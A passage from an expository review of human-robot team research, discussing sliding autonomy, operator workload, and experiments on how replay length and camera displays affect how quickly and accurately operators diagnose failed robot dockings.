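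The effect of leaving out failed runs is harder to guess for workload. Runs that are going wrong are probably the most stressful, so the published scores may be too low in every mode with an operator.

Simmons and colleagues wrote in 2007 that active monitoring made relatively little difference except to workload, which was much lower for operators who did not have to watch constantly. The 2006 trial gives this only weak support, because one of its two users, User 1, reported a low workload when waiting for calls, but User 2 reported a high one. The large drop in workload was from teleoperation to sliding autonomy in general, and Heger and Singh claimed only that drop in their 2006 paper.

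### When more human control was faster

A trial at Brigham Young University seemed to give the opposite result. In *Experiments in Human-Robot Teams* (2003), Nielsen, Goodrich and Crandall had one person help three robots map an indoor environment. The person could control each robot in one of three ways. With teleoperation, the person drove the robot with a joystick and marked each landmark. With directions, the person told it which way to go at the next junction. With regions, the person pointed out an area on the map and the robot explored it alone.

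The researchers calculated workload from joystick movements, mouse speed, clicks and switches between robots. The result measures activity and is not comparable with the NASA-TLX scores.

| How the person controlled the three robots | Average time | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| Two by directions, one by teleoperation | 525 s | 0.63 |
| Three by directions | 569 s | 0.23 |
| One by regions, one by directions, one by teleoperation | 610 s | 0.62 |
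| Two by directions, one by regions | 675 s | 0.20 |
| Two by regions, one by directions | 773 s | 0.09 |
| Two by regions, one by teleoperation | 775 s | 0.59 |
| Three by regions | 984 s | 0.06 |

In this trial, Nielsen and colleagues never let anyone teleoperate more than one of the three robots, because they thought the workload would be too high. So no arrangement was pure teleoperation, although Sellner and colleagues cite the trial as one in which pure teleoperation performed best.

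The table gives little support for teleoperation. Teleoperating one robot while directing the other two saved 44 seconds compared with directing all three, but nearly tripled the workload. When the other two explored regions, teleoperating the third was no faster than directing it and created over six times the workload. Times also varied most when users teleoperated one robot, because less experienced users sometimes became overwhelmed. Most of the gain came from telling the robots where to turn, which took little effort.

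In *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (2003), Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, of the same laboratory, had 23 people guide three simulated robots to a series of goals in a maze, using only directions and regions. The teams generally finished sooner when more of the robots worked by regions, the reverse of the laboratory's earlier result. The difference may be due to the task. A mapping robot working on its own followed walls to discover what was there, and a person could choose better places to look. In the maze, each robot had a known destination and planned its own route, so there was less for a person to improve.

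Whether human control speeds up a team therefore depends on whether the person or the software is better at that step. In the square assembly, the software guided the beam well, while a person using a puck and a flat camera image was slow. The visual search was more like the mapping task, because it depended on knowing where to look. This is a reason to pass control one task at a time, as the Carnegie Mellon system did, rather than set one level of human control for the whole job.

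### What happens when nobody is watching

The 2006 trial compared an operator who watched with one who was busy elsewhere, but did not measure how long a robot in trouble waited for attention. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) measured this wait in the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, which had 80 participants in all. Sixteen people guided a simulated robot, which sometimes got stuck, through a maze while solving sums. In one condition they drove the robot themselves, and in the other they gave it a series of points to follow.

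Without an alert, people took significantly longer to deal with a stopped robot when it had been following points on its own. A sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. More autonomous robots free the operator to do other work, but their breakdowns are easier to miss. This supports having the robots ask for help, provided they can detect that they are in trouble.

In another experiment, 11 people led three robots that had to tag three opponents, and at intervals they had to leave the robots entirely to play Tetris. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at once to tag it. Goodrich and colleagues compared a setup in which robots switched behaviour on their own with one that also let the operator move the whole team together. With the team command, the robots made fewer contacts with opponents while the operator was attending to them, but many more during the interruptions. The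 operators spent more of their time planning, and their plans worked better while they were away. A team built for system-initiative mode needs plans that work without the operator more than it needs a fast response to commands. However, contacts did not always lead to tags, and a robot that did well alone did not always help the team.

Goodrich and colleagues describe the trade-offs between time, quality and workload in the Carnegie Mellon trial as strongly evident. This description is fair for time and workload when teleoperation is one of the alternatives, but too strong for success rates, where the p-value was about 0.10.

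*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment*, a later experiment with a single robot, compared changes of control initiated by the robot with those initiated by the operator. When the robot initiated them, the work was more efficient and operators reported less workload on the NASA-TLX, but they understood the situation less well than when they initiated the changes themselves. The lower workload agrees with what Simmons and colleagues claimed for operators who wait for a call. The Carnegie Mellon team trials did not directly measure operators' understanding of the situation, which matters most when a robot asks for help.

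## An experiment on how quickly operators grasp a robot's problem

Earlier research on situational awareness mostly concerned people in constant contact with a machine, such as pilots and the operators of search-and-rescue robots. An operator who helps the assembly robots only when called has to rebuild that awareness each time, while the robot waits.

A live picture shows the result of a failure but not the movements that led to it, so the Carnegie Mellon software replayed the last few seconds with each request for help. But replays take time to watch, and several pictures take longer to interpret than one. Sellner and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what the replay should contain and how long it should be.

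### Diagnosing failed dockings

Thirty-two people watched recordings of attempted dockings and said why the robot had asked for help, choosing from seven kinds of error. Beforehand, they read a description of the task and the robots and saw one example of each error. They played a video game between trials so that they would turn to each problem from another task, as an operator on call would.

The researchers compared four displays:

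- video from one of the Roving Eye's cameras
- that video plus a drawn view of the beam and connector, seen from above and from the front of the beam
- that video plus two others, one from a fisheye camera on top of the Crane and one from a camera outside the workspace
- all of these together

The researchers combined each display with four replay lengths: 0 s (a still picture), 5 s, 10 s and 20 s. This made 16 conditions. Each person did six trials in each of four conditions, and the experiment had 768 trials in total. The researchers assigned the conditions using Latin squares, grids in which each item appears once in every row and column, so that differences between people and practice would not favour any one condition.

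### Faster answers and better answers

People answered fastest with the single video and a replay of 5 to 10 s, whether or not they also had the drawn view. They were most accurate with the additional videos and the longest replay. The table lists the better option where the difference was statistically significant and a dash where it was not.

| Comparison | Faster | More accurate |
|---|---|---|
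| Still picture or 5 s | 5 s | – |
| Still picture or 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Still picture or 20 s | – | 20 s |
| 5 s or 10 s | – | – |
| 5 s or 20 s | 5 s | 20 s |
| 10 s or 20 s | 10 s | – |
| One video or video plus drawing | – | – |
| One video or three videos | One video | Three videos |
| One video or everything | One video | Everything |
| Video plus drawing or three videos | Video plus drawing | – |
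| Video plus drawing or everything | Video plus drawing | – |
| Three videos or everything | – | – |

If none of these 24 differences were real, the usual one-in-twenty threshold would still produce about one significant result by chance. The researchers found 13, so the general pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Sellner and colleagues concluded that a designer has to choose between speed and accuracy. The table suggests that a compromise may sacrifice little of either. Operators were faster and more accurate with a 10 s replay than with a still picture, and they were faster with it than with a 20 s replay, without being significantly less accurate. They were also faster using the video with the drawn view than using three videos, again with no significant loss of accuracy. Operators in the team trials had much the same display.

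The experiment could still easily have missed a small loss of accuracy, such as five percentage points. If the trials were spread evenly, there were 192 for each replay length and each display. With accuracy around 70%, and treating every trial as independent, that would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 13 percentage points.

The researchers believed that extra videos slowed people down by making them combine several views in their heads. They thought the drawing took less effort because it was more abstract, but acknowledged they had no direct proof.

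### Two accounts of the best display

The group published the experiment twice in 2006, first in a conference paper in March and then in a journal paper four months later. In the conference paper, *Attaining Situational Awareness for Sliding Autonomy*, Sellner, Hiatt and colleagues (2006) reported that people were most accurate with 10 s of three videos. In the journal paper, the group reported that 20 s was the best length for accuracy.

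The two results can both be true, because the conference paper reports the best combination of display and length, while the journal paper reports the best length across all four displays. The three-video display could work best at 10 s even if the other displays worked better at 20 s. The disagreement has little practical importance, since accuracy did not differ significantly between 10 s and 20 s overall.

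The papers also differ slightly on speed. The conference paper reports that operators were fastest with 5 to 10 s of one video, whereas the journal paper reports the shortest average time for the video with the drawn view, also 5 to 10 s long. Here too, the difference between the two displays was not significant.

Which combination worked best is less certain than the broad trends. With the trials spread evenly, only eight people saw each combination, so one or two unusually quick or careful people could have changed the result.

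### What the times include

People had to watch the whole clip before answering, and the researchers timed them from the start of playback, so lengthening the replay from 10 s to 20 s added 10 s to the shortest possible answer time. That alone could explain why people answered more slowly with longer replays, though Sellner and colleagues suggested the reason was that people can take in and remember only so much useful information.

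The same rule makes the advantage over a still picture more convincing. People shown a still could answer immediately, yet on average they took longer than people who had to watch a 10 s clip first. After the clip ended, its viewers must have needed at least 10 s less to decide than people shown the still. Even the 20 s replay was not significantly slower than the still, although its viewers had to wait 20 s before answering.

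If people had been allowed to answer during playback, the researchers could have seen when each person had enough information. An operator in a real control room could also stop the replay once they recognised the problem, so a long recording would not always delay the answer.

The training may have favoured the fullest display. It showed all seven example errors with every picture and a 20 s replay, so people who later saw one video and a still had to recognise the same errors from much less information. This could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

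In their 2007 summary, Simmons and colleagues wrote that beyond some point more data only slows the operator, and that this point depends on the scenario. This fairly describes the response times but leaves out accuracy, which was highest with the longest replay.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

The researchers timed only the diagnosis, not the repair. They pointed out that a wrong diagnosis could lead to wasted work, so accuracy might matter more to the team's speed than their results suggested.

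As a hypothetical example, suppose people take 15 s with a simple display and are right 70% of the time, and take 28 s with a fuller display and are right 85% of the time. The fuller display takes 13 s more per call but prevents a mistake in 15% of calls. It therefore saves time overall if a mistake wastes more than about 87 s (13 ÷ 0.15), which is only a fifth of the time the robots took to assemble one beam under full autonomy. The case for the fuller display would be stronger if a mistake could also ruin the structure.

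The people in the experiment were also new to the system, unlike the operators in the team trials. An experienced operator might recognise a wedged beam from a few seconds of one video. Sellner and colleagues expected experts might need less footage and proposed repeating the experiment with them.

The task was also narrower than a real call for help. Everyone knew that the problem involved docking and that one of seven errors had occurred, whereas an operator helping several teams might first have to work out which structure was on the screen and what the robot had been trying to do.

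### Adding orientation time to the user model

The group wanted these measurements for the user model, so that a robot deciding whether to ask for help would account for the time the operator needs to understand the problem as well as the time to fix it.

Even a short delay while the operator gets oriented can change whether the robot should call right away. In the earlier worked example, the cutoff for handing over a task immediately was 90 s, so an operator who needs 80 s would get it without the robot trying first. If getting oriented adds 15 s, the total is 95 s, and the robot should try once before calling.

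But adding the same delay to every prediction would be wrong. An operator in mixed-initiative mode who has been watching the robots may need almost no time to get oriented, while one who has just left another task may need a lot. The software also started timing an attempt as soon as control changed hands, so an operator's recorded times may already include some of the delay, and adding it again would make the operator look too slow. Times from teleoperated runs would not include this delay, because the operator was in control throughout.

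### When a replay does not help

Replays had done much worse in an experiment the year before. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) had 35 people watch about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval display and report important changes, such as an aircraft turning towards their ship. The screen went blank five times in each 15-minute session, for 30 seconds or two minutes each time, while the aircraft kept moving.

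Some people could replay what they had missed at 20 times normal speed. They took an average of 32 s to report a change that had happened during an interruption, compared with 23 s for people who had only the current display. They also reported only half of the changes. Once the researchers allowed for how hard the changes were to spot, people with basic replay were significantly slower than people with no aid. People still used the replay about 30 times per session.

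The best aid was a table in which the software listed each change as it happened. Selecting an entry highlighted the aircraft on the map. People with this table took 10 s to report a change that had occurred during an interruption, and they missed none.

The results probably differ from those of the docking experiment because the airspace task required more searching. People had to notice a few changes among dozens of moving aircraft, and a fast replay made them search the whole scene again. Those watching a failed docking already knew where to look, and the movement of one beam could reveal the cause.

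A list of events could still help an assembly operator by showing, for example, that the Crane had braced the connector, the arm had begun to push and the Roving Eye had then lost the marker. The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a similar aid, an interactive timeline of past events, which helped supervisors of drone teams recover from interruptions faster and more accurately. But software can list only what it detects, so the operator would still need the video when the assembly robots could not detect whether a beam had seated.

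Better displays can also reduce the effort of combining views. Nielsen, Goodrich and Ricks (2007), in *Ecological Interfaces for Improving Mobile Robot Teleoperation*, placed a robot's video, map and position in a single three-dimensional scene instead of separate windows. With the combined scene, 32 people drove a simulated robot through a maze 15% faster and had 87% fewer collisions. Eight people driving a real robot were 51% faster and had 93% fewer collisions. These people were driving continuously, not answering a call, but the results fit the Carnegie Mellon group's suspicion that separate videos are slow to combine. They also suggest that an operator could have more information without losing speed.

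### Helping a stopped vehicle

*The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness* (Schrank, Kaas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tradeoff between speed and accuracy when people assisted an automated vehicle. In the study, 37 people helped a simulated shuttle bus that had stopped at a junction because it could not get information from the traffic light. They watched the oncoming traffic and pressed a button when they thought the bus could safely turn left. The researchers varied the camera position and the fog, and in half the trials the software drew boxes around other road users.

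The boxes made people slower to decide, but the bus had fewer collisions. Schrank and colleagues suggest that people waited until they were sure they had seen everyone. They also consider that the boxes and the video may have competed for visual attention, which is close to the Carnegie Mellon group's explanation for why people answered slowly when they had several videos. Although people took longer with the boxes, they reported less mental effort.

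The study measured the consequences of a bad decision, which the docking experiment did not. Its decision times are a poorer measure of how quickly people get oriented, because they include waiting for a gap in the traffic. Someone who understood the junction at once but let a doubtful gap pass would have a long decision time. The bus sent live video with no replay, so the study cannot show whether a recording of its approach would have helped.

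There was not always a trade-off between speed and safety. Fog increased collisions without significantly changing decision times. People decided slightly faster with the bird's-eye view than with a view from above and behind the bus, but the camera position had no significant overall effect on collisions.

Schrank and colleagues recommend giving remote operators as much time as they need. The Carnegie Mellon software set time limits, so an operator who needed longer than usual to understand a problem could run out of time just as the repair began.
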